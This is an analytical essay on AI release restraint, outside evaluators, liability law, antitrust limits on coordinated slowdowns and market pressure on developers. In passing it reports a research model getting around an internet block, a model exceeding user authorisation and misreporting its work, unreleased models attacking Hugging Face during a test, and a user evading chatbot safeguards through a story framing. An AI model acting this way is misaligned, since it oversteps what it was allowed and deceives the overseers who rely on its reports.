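The pledge on evaluators spread fastest. Sam Altman matched it on the day Amodei made it, but carrying it out took longer. By 15 October Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman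 had promised. He also noted that OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling a later, weaker commitment and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Before the agreements were signed, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

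Outside evaluators could make restraint easier to copy. In the game, a developer tests only if it believes its rival is testing too, and an evaluator with access to both could tell each what the other is doing. But the details that would convince a rival may also help it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival therefore has to trust METR's judgement, since it cannot check the reasoning.

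OpenAI's pauses immediately interrupted its own training, so they are better evidence of restraint than the pledges. It stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused again when a research model got around a block on internet access on 20 September, and resumed on 1 October after testing its defences, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

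No general slowdown followed OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced Argon on 30 September. Both products must have been close to ready beforehand, so these launches do not show that anyone exploited the pause. OpenAI had also paused in response to a security failure, and a company with no such failure had less reason to do the same.

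OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety involves a "trade-off". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives the example that OpenAI had made the model more willing to persist with hard tasks and had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

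In the game, this looks like a developer with a high c. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait whatever Google or Anthropic did. Mythos Preview, by contrast, worked well, and the main danger was to people who were not Anthropic's customers. Withholding a good product is stronger evidence of a company's willingness to protect outsiders than withholding a faulty one.

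The delay was short, and in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and through its API. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for the ability to speed up AI development, the first time one of its public models had reached that level. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters but did not limit the model to vetted users.

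Developers' statements about the pace of AI development need to be considered separately from their release dates. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the calls for an industry-wide slowdown, and cited Meta's delay of a Muse model while doing so. His view was compatible with caution about a particular model, just as Amodei's call for a slower pace was compatible with launching Opus 5.5 ten days later.

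### Google's two weeks

Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest later case of a restricted initial release. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google opened it first to vetted organisations through a security programme called Fairwind, which forbids them to resell or share their access. In an interview quoted in Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for the Gemini models, said Google started this way because it gave the company "more confidence" and got a model trained for cyber defence to defenders as soon as possible.

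Google had been a Glasswing partner since April and had almost six months to study Anthropic's programme, so it is more plausible that Google copied Anthropic than that OpenAI did so in one week. Google may also have had a commercial motive. Before the launch, Bloomberg reported that some people at Google feared Argon would not match its rivals. A restricted release let Google announce Argon and publish its scores before it was ready to sell the model. Used this way, restriction lets a developer compete sooner, and the announcement may make other developers hurry.

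On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access to the model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Users of the free Gemini service still had to wait, as Digital Trends noted in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

| Model | Restricted access begins | Wider paid access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | By 12 June, as Fable 5 with safeguards | At most 66 days |
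| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 September | 1 day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to paying users "over the coming days". Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business and Pro customers were getting it a day later. This may have been just an ordinary gradual launch.

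So other companies also started with selected users, but they waited far less than the 12 or 24 weeks in Landolt and colleagues' calculations before releasing more widely. At the speed those calculations assume, a defender who started work on a new flaw with Mythos Preview would need about ten weeks to ship a patch. Two weeks would be enough to find some flaws and fix the easiest.

Competition is one explanation for the shorter waits, since each company had more rivals close behind it by September. Better filters are another. If a public model reliably refuses to write exploits, attackers gain little when the restricted period ends, and defenders can keep their advantage through a separate version for vetted users. Anthropic's arrangement with Fable and Mythos works like a restricted period that lasts until someone defeats the filters or a rival publishes an unfiltered equivalent.

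### What the government asked for

Some of this restraint may have come from the US government rather than from competitors. A June 2026 order provided for voluntary testing of advanced models before release, and Google took part in the government's voluntary review before opening Argon to the public. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. If so, we can learn little from that release about whether Anthropic's example had spread, because two companies that hold back after similar requests may look as if one is following the other.

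Asking every developer to wait can help with the problem in the game, because it gives each one a reason to expect the others to wait. A voluntary request does this only if developers expect one another to comply. With c = 3, the chance of being beaten to market has to stay below one-third, so a single rival needs to be more than two-thirds likely to comply. With five rivals acting independently, each needs to be about 92% likely to comply. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does would make a single refusal even more damaging.

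The accord that the leading US companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary. The signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but this does not commit them to delaying releases. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) objects that the companies still control much of what outsiders can see and publish. Anthropic funds the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group.

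Unlike the other restrictions, export controls were not Anthropic's choice. They stopped the use of two models within a day but applied to only one company. A compulsory rule for a single developer leaves its rivals free to serve its customers, which is also what makes unilateral restraint expensive. The companies could agree to delay together, but that might break competition law.

### Who gets the head start

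Restricted release puts those without access at a disadvantage. Glasswing's launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world, while a small hospital or a town council faces the same attackers and could not get the model in April. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could improve them months before smaller competitors had the chance. The developer also benefits, because it can choose its customers and charge a high price while nobody else has a comparable product. A company might therefore exaggerate a model's dangers to sell scarce access to the model.

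The main reply is that large companies maintain software that everyone uses. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which made it safer even for people who have never heard of Anthropic. For the same reason, giving the model to the maintainers of a browser or an operating system protects more people than giving it to the same number of small firms. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and its prices have fallen by 68% since April, to $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2.

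This answers the complaint about shared software better than the complaint about other software. The hospital gets the repaired browser, but nobody has checked its booking system, written by a local contractor, for flaws. An attacker who gains access to a similar model will find them first. The game in *The Oracle's Gambit* has only one defender, who always gets the new model, so its estimated benefit applies to people the programme reaches, directly or through a patch.

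Anthropic has since widened access. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without going through the verification programme. This helps many more defenders, and a tool limited to one job is harder to misuse than the whole model. But only organisations with an Enterprise contract benefit. A developer could meet more of the objection by offering small organisations the same scanning service at a low price during the restricted period, when they have no other way to use the model.

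## Legal liability in the decision to release

When a company releases a model too early, much of the harm may fall on people who never accepted the risk, and voluntary promises don't compensate them. Courts and regulators can make the company pay. The prospect of paying adds to c, the loss a developer in the two-developer game expects from releasing an untested model.

### What a claimant has to prove

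A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused them a loss as a result. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, even if the harm is severe.

Under strict product liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be a bad design or a missing warning. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI partly on this basis. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, they argue that ChatGPT didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. American courts may also ask whether a safer design was practical at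 a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

A government body can impose a regulatory penalty even if no one was harmed. It has to prove that the company broke a particular rule, for instance by failing to report an accident, and the money usually goes to the state.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Negligence depends on how much care is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand treated this as a comparison of costs. A company owes a precaution when

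**B < P × L**

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose that delaying release by a month for more testing would cost a developer $80 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion harm from 3% to 1%. The delay would prevent 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million of expected harm, which is more than it would cost, so the developer has a duty to delay.

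The developer's own calculation may differ. If claimants could prove only one in five such harms against it, waiting would save the developer $20 million in expected damages but cost it $80 million, so a company that cared only about money would release the model. It would wait only if claimants could prove more than four in five.

Harms can go unproved because, for example, fraud victims never learn that the criminal used an AI model, or because the criminal used three models and it is unclear which one mattered. The company may also be unable to pay. If it has only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, and the saving from waiting is again about $20 million, even if claimants can prove every case. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, which could make up for the cases nobody proves, but they generally do so only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

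The formula also requires numbers that nobody has. If testing cut the risk from 3% to 1.5% instead of 1%, it would prevent $75 million of expected harm, less than the $80 million cost of the delay, and the developer would not be required to delay. A developer could also argue that users lose out by waiting. If they would lose another $30 million, the delay would cost $110 million in total, more than the $100 million of expected harm prevented by cutting the risk to 1%.

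A developer in a race can also argue that a rival's model would have done the same harm. If that were true half the time, waiting would prevent only $50 million of harm. The accounting rule relies on the same counterfactual reasoning, but a court might be reluctant to accept the argument, because several careless companies could each excuse themselves by pointing to the others.

### How one company's liability affects the others

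Courts judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. If one developer releases a model with a cheap filter that blocks most requests for cyberattacks, someone suing another developer can use the filter as evidence that such protection was practical. A careful release can therefore raise the standard that courts expect all developers to meet.

Claimants can also use a company's safeguards against it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her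 parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for medicines. OpenAI had not yet answered in court but said it had since discontinued the model. If the parents' argument succeeds, company lawyers may advise publishing less about safeguards, which would make it harder for rivals to learn from those safeguards.

Bad practice can spread in a similar way. A developer that skipped a test can argue that nobody else in the industry runs it either. Courts treat custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but they can reject it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and the court found the owners liable even though most tug owners didn't supply them. A court could likewise decide that AI developers should have run a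 test that most of them skip. Until one does, companies that relax their safeguards because a competitor did are helping to create a custom that all of them could cite in their defense.

A first judgment would give every developer a better idea of its own liability. Suppose the month's delay would cost a smaller company $30 million, and the company assumes that claimants could prove one harm in five. It expects waiting to save $20 million in liability, less than the delay would cost, so it releases. Then a jury finds another developer liable on similar evidence, and the company's lawyers raise their estimate to two in five. The company now expects waiting to save $40 million, so it waits, although nobody has sued it.

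In the game, A tests if it thinks the chance that B will release now is below (c − 2)/3. Suppose a judgment against a third company convinces A that releasing untested carries an extra 12% chance of losing 10 units, which adds 1.2 to c. If c was 3.5, it rises to 4.7, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If A thinks B is 60% likely to release now, A would have released before the judgment but tests after it. B has read about the same judgment, so A may also lower its 60% estimate.

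The same increase would not change A's decision if c started at 0.5. It would rise to 1.7, which is still below 2, so A would release regardless of what it expected B to do. And c rises only if testing lowers the expected damages, so a developer that expects to pay the same damages whether or not it tests has no legal reason to test.

### What the chatbot cases are about

The leading American lawsuits over harm from AI models concern conversations with chatbots, not cyberattacks or weapons. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the makers of the Character.AI chatbot app over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The judge also declined to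 hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The judge also let the mother pursue Google, on the theory that Google had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. So a company may face a claim over a model that another company released. The ruling does not bind other courts, and because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, no jury decided whether the design was defective.

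The Raines sued in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes seven claims, among them strict liability and negligence for both the design and the lack of warnings. They are suing OpenAI, Sam Altman personally, and unnamed employees and investors. Suing individuals could affect a launch decision more than suing the company alone, because the people who approve the launch may have to defend themselves.

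OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, mostly concerns the cause of Adam's death. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, which takes the family's side, summarises the company's position. OpenAI argued that Adam broke its terms of use, that he was under 18 and lacked his parents' consent, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services more than 100 times, and that he got round the safeguards by claiming to be writing a story. If a court accepts that users who evade safeguards are responsible for the result, developers will have less reason to make safeguards hard to evade.

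In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge could manage them together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By June there were at least 18 related cases, and more families have sued since. In October lawyers filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness and two for people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

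Several of these cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, and include an allegation about the race between developers. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the plaintiffs allege that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May, ordered a launch one day earlier, and so squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. If this is true, OpenAI shortened its tests because it expected a rival's release, an effect that outsiders have found hard to establish. The plaintiffs can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over its schedules and test plans.

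Proof of a rushed launch would help the plaintiffs show carelessness, but they would still have to link the missing tests to a particular death. A test for bioweapons knowledge, for example, would not have shown whether the model encouraged suicidal users. Still, a developer that shortens its testing because of a rival creates documents that a jury may later read, so rushing carries more legal risk than an ordinary early launch.

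A developer can be sued over harm to people who aren't its customers. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and both estates are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, his in federal court and hers in state court. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the federal case as a duplicate, because whether ChatGPT caused his suicide is a different question from whether it caused her death (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

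OpenAI disputes that product liability law applies to it. In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The second argument matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a cyberattack or a biological attack would also involve a criminal who chose to commit it.

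### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion in a copyright case, the largest legal payment by an AI developer. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not.

The case offers little guidance on liability for releasing a model, because Anthropic's exposure came from how it collected the books. It would have faced the same claim if it had kept Claude internal. The settlement covered past conduct and left authors free to sue over what the model produces. But it showed other developers how much a company had paid per book for using pirate libraries. The parties in *Garcia* did not publish their terms, so other companies learned much less from that settlement about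 what a harmful release might cost.

### Suits and investigations by governments

Governments can sue a developer without waiting for an injured person to do so. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it hid safety risks while marketing ChatGPT to children. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits with similar allegations that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. These states rely on consumer-protection laws, under which a company's own advertising can be used as evidence against it. A developer that calls its model safe at launch therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by not making the claim.

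California has sued OpenAI over the attack that unreleased models carried out on Hugging Face during a test. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly built and tested experimental technology without the protection and monitoring needed to keep the public safe. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces (tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*). If California wins, developers will have less reason to think they can avoid liability by keeping a model internal. They would carry some of the risk whether or not they released it, which would slightly weaken the legal case for holding back a release and strengthen the case for safer testing.

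At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks after that confirmation, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

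Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and also covers marketing, and the FTC reportedly intends to make executives testify under oath. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a security test hack somebody. The FTC is still investigating and has not found that either company broke the law. The inquiry could still change behaviour by giving a regulator access to internal test plans, and other developers may start writing theirs expecting a regulator to read them.

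### Europe's product liability directive

The European Union has settled by statute that software is a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive also covers software that customers use over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law.

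A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if it doesn't, and the company can't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker exploited the flaw. Only individuals, not businesses, can claim. They can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes, so the directive could cover cases like those against OpenAI.

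In the Hand example, such rules would raise the share of harms that claimants can prove. If that share rose from one in five to one in two, waiting would save the developer $50 million instead of $20 million. That is still less than the $80 million cost of delay, so this developer would release anyway, but a developer whose delay would cost $40 million would now wait.

The directive covers only products that reach the market after the deadline, so a developer with a nearly finished model had a reason to launch before then. That advantage may not last, especially for companies that host their models and update them frequently. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a substantial update after the deadline can bring an older product under the new rules.

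In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a national law to implement the EU's new product liability directive. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government still expected to meet the deadline. The delay matters because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned separate directive on AI liability amid concern about over-regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI. It does not expect to report until late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

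### Fines and safety laws

Some recent laws punish companies for breaking safety rules, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

| Law | In force | Largest penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
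| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million, far more than the month's delay in the Hand example would cost. The American penalties are far smaller, and a company that would lose $80 million by waiting a month will not wait to avoid a $1 million fine.

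California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may influence releases more through the disclosures they require than through their penalties. Both require large developers to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents. Only the state can collect the penalties, but an injured person suing for negligence can compare the published policy with what the company did. California's AB 316 also prevents developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

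A legislature can also lower c. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Such a defence encourages testing if certification is demanding, because developers must pass to get it. If certification is easy, the defence removes their reason to test further. The certifying bodies would also compete for developers' business, which could make them lenient.

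### Federal attempts to override the states

American developers would prefer one national standard, and the federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. EPIC, a privacy organisation, replied that the agency has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

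The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In November 2026 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed changing it to override only state laws that protect people less than the bill does. Her party had just won both houses of Congress, and she may proceed without the bill's Republican sponsor, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

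This dispute affects lawsuits less than it may seem to. The FRONTIER Act would keep state laws that apply to everyone, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. Even if the original version passed, the Raines could presumably continue their case. Developers would avoid fifty sets of reporting rules, but they could still face jury verdicts, which cost more and are harder to predict.

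### Open weights and hosted models

A developer still controls a hosted model after release, but not a model whose weights it has published. This difference affects how easily an injured person can prove a case and whom they can sue.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The developer's logs may record the conversation | Any record belongs to whoever ran the model |
| Causation | The claimant can point to answers from a known version | The developer can blame changes that somebody else made |
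| Likely defendants | The developer and companies that built products on its model | The user, the host, companies that modified the model or built it into products, and perhaps the original developer |

European law reflects this difference in control. Matheson explains that a manufacturer remains responsible for a product after sale as long as it can still supply updates. The developer of a hosted model can do this. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market legally becomes its manufacturer. A company that removes an open model's safeguards and sells the result would therefore probably be liable for its defects.

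The directive also excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it. The exclusion should cover a university that publishes a model for research. It is less clear whether it covers Meta or Alibaba, because they give away weights partly to help businesses that make money.

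These rules can give developers a reason to prefer open weights, because liability can be weakest for that form of release, even though nobody can reverse it. In the Hand example, suppose claimants can prove one harm in five against a hosted model but only one in twenty against an open one. Waiting a month then saves the hosted developer $20 million in damages but the open developer only $5 million.

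Developers know that people strip the safeguards from open models, so a claimant can reasonably answer the argument about modification by saying that a careful developer would have foreseen this and tested the model with its safeguards removed. The Hand formula also supports more testing before publication, because the developer can't correct a mistake later. If a company would find and fix a fault in a hosted model after a week, while copies of an open model would keep the fault for years, the expected harm from the open model may be many times as great.

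Businesses that use open models may pass some of the pressure from liability back to developers. A bank that faces liability for a chatbot built on an open model has a reason to choose one with a good safety record, or to demand a contract with a supplier that will share the cost. This pressure does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals don't care about safety records or contracts.

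### When rivals agree to wait

A developer in the middle range of the game would test if it knew its rival would, so the two could agree to test. In the United States, such an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that some agreements between competitors are automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, and the law firm thinks the court would then be unlikely to accept safety as a justification. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

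Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society that had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to test could prevent a lot of harm to outsiders, but this might count for little in an American competition case because it isn't a benefit to competition.

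On 18 September 2026, paying subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace. The plaintiffs' main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with him the same day. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to "collective restraint", which they claim makes their subscriptions less valuable.

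The plaintiffs will need to prove that an agreement existed, and public approval of an essay is weak evidence of one. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, which would be unexpected from a company that had agreed to slow down. The suit may still make company lawyers wary of any conversation about release dates. In the game with c = 3.5, A releases if the lawyers forbid B from calling, but one honest phone call could lower A's estimate of the probability that B will release from 60% to 40%, and A would then test.

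Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Amodei had suggested a narrower waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

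Competition officials have been sceptical. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning large companies would use it to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's competition division under President Biden, argued that the law already permits genuine work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these remarks and cites a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. But that policy doesn't settle whether they can coordinate release dates, the kind of coordination that would help in the game. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating in November whether an exemption was needed.

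Shared safety standards can exclude competitors as well as dangerous models, so the worry about moats has some basis. *The “Safety” Cartel* describes an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing could break the Sherman Act because its members got a powerful model that others could not buy. Companies also lack official guidance, because the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and officials were still considering a replacement in 2026.

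A law requiring all developers to test their models would remove most of this antitrust risk, because each developer would be following the law and not an agreement. American competition law generally allows developers to lobby for such a law together. Using independent evaluators, the part of Amodei's proposal that Anthropic adopted alone, doesn't require an agreement between rivals either. But if an evaluator told one company another's launch date, that could give a future plaintiff much stronger evidence of an agreement than an essay would.

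### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Supporters of strict liability start from the harm that remains after reasonable care. In the Hand example, a developer that waits a month still leaves a 1% chance of a $5 billion harm, or $50 million on average. Under negligence law it doesn't have to pay for this harm, because it took reasonable care, so the victims bear the loss. If the developer expects to earn $40 million from the release after paying for the delay, it will release the model even though the expected harm is greater than its profit. Under strict liability it would have to find a safer design or hold the model back. Claimants also wouldn't have to reconstruct a company's testing from internal documents, and the company would have a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought to require.

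The main objection to strict liability is that a developer's profit is only part of a model's value. If a release would earn the developer $40 million, give users $60 million in benefits beyond what they pay, and cause $50 million of harm, strict liability would prevent it even though the total benefit exceeds the harm. This objection is strong for models with wide benefits, such as those that help with medical research, but weaker where the developer could charge users more to cover the risk. Strict liability also does not solve the problem of proving causation. If claimants can link only one harm in five to the model, the developer expects to pay $10 million instead of $50 million and still releases it.

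Opponents of heavy liability argue that it would leave the field to a few rich companies. A large developer can spread legal costs over millions of customers, while a start-up may not survive one lawsuit. Volunteers who publish free weights have no sales to pay for insurance. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, similarly thinks differing state rules could cost small businesses the most and lead some to withdraw from certain states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

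For very large harms, though, ordinary liability gives small companies the least incentive to take care. A start-up with $50 million can lose at most $50 million, so a test that cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster by two percentage points saves it at most $1 million in expected damages. It may reasonably ignore a risk that would worry Google. Lawmakers could require every developer to insure against $1 billion of harm, for example. If the chance of disaster is 3% without the test and 1% with it, an insurer would have to charge at least $30 million for an untested model and $10 million for a tested one. The lower premium would reward testing, but a volunteer project couldn't afford either.

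Lawmakers usually compromise by exempting small or non-commercial developers, as with the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold and the European exclusion for free software. These exemptions protect most researchers at little risk to the public, because most small models can't do much damage. The risk is greater when a small group modifies a powerful open model, since the group may spend very little on computing and still produce a very dangerous model.

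If liability drove out some developers, it would also give the rest less reason to rush, because a developer with fewer rivals is less likely to be beaten to market. Opponents of liability rarely count this in its favour. However, customers would face higher prices and less choice, and the remaining companies would find it easier to agree on a slower pace, legally or illegally.

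## Reputation, revenue and the developer's own interests

A court can make a developer pay only after someone sues and wins. Investors, customers, business partners, staff and governments can punish it sooner by withdrawing money or cooperation. They may do so because a release caused harm, but also because it came too late or with too many restrictions.

### Who can punish a developer

| Group | After a harmful release | After a late or restricted release |
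|---|---|---|
| Investors | Sell their shares | Sell their shares, or put less into the next funding round |
| Large customers | Cancel, or demand stronger contracts | Buy a rival's model |
| Cloud partners | Stop reselling the model | Promote their own models instead |
| Staff | Resign, or speak out | Join a company that launches more |
| Governments | Investigate, sue or restrict the model | Stop buying from a company that limits how they use it |
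| The public | Stop using the product and press politicians to act | Get used to a rival's product |

In October 2026 Anthropic published its finances for the first time, because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers had supplied about 25% of its revenue that year, and that many customers could leave at any time. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83% of its revenue in the first half of the year depended on how much customers used its models, so those customers can cut their spending without cancelling anything.

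Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, but they also sell competing models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own products in price or placement. A delayed Anthropic launch would hurt Google as a shareholder but help it as a competitor.

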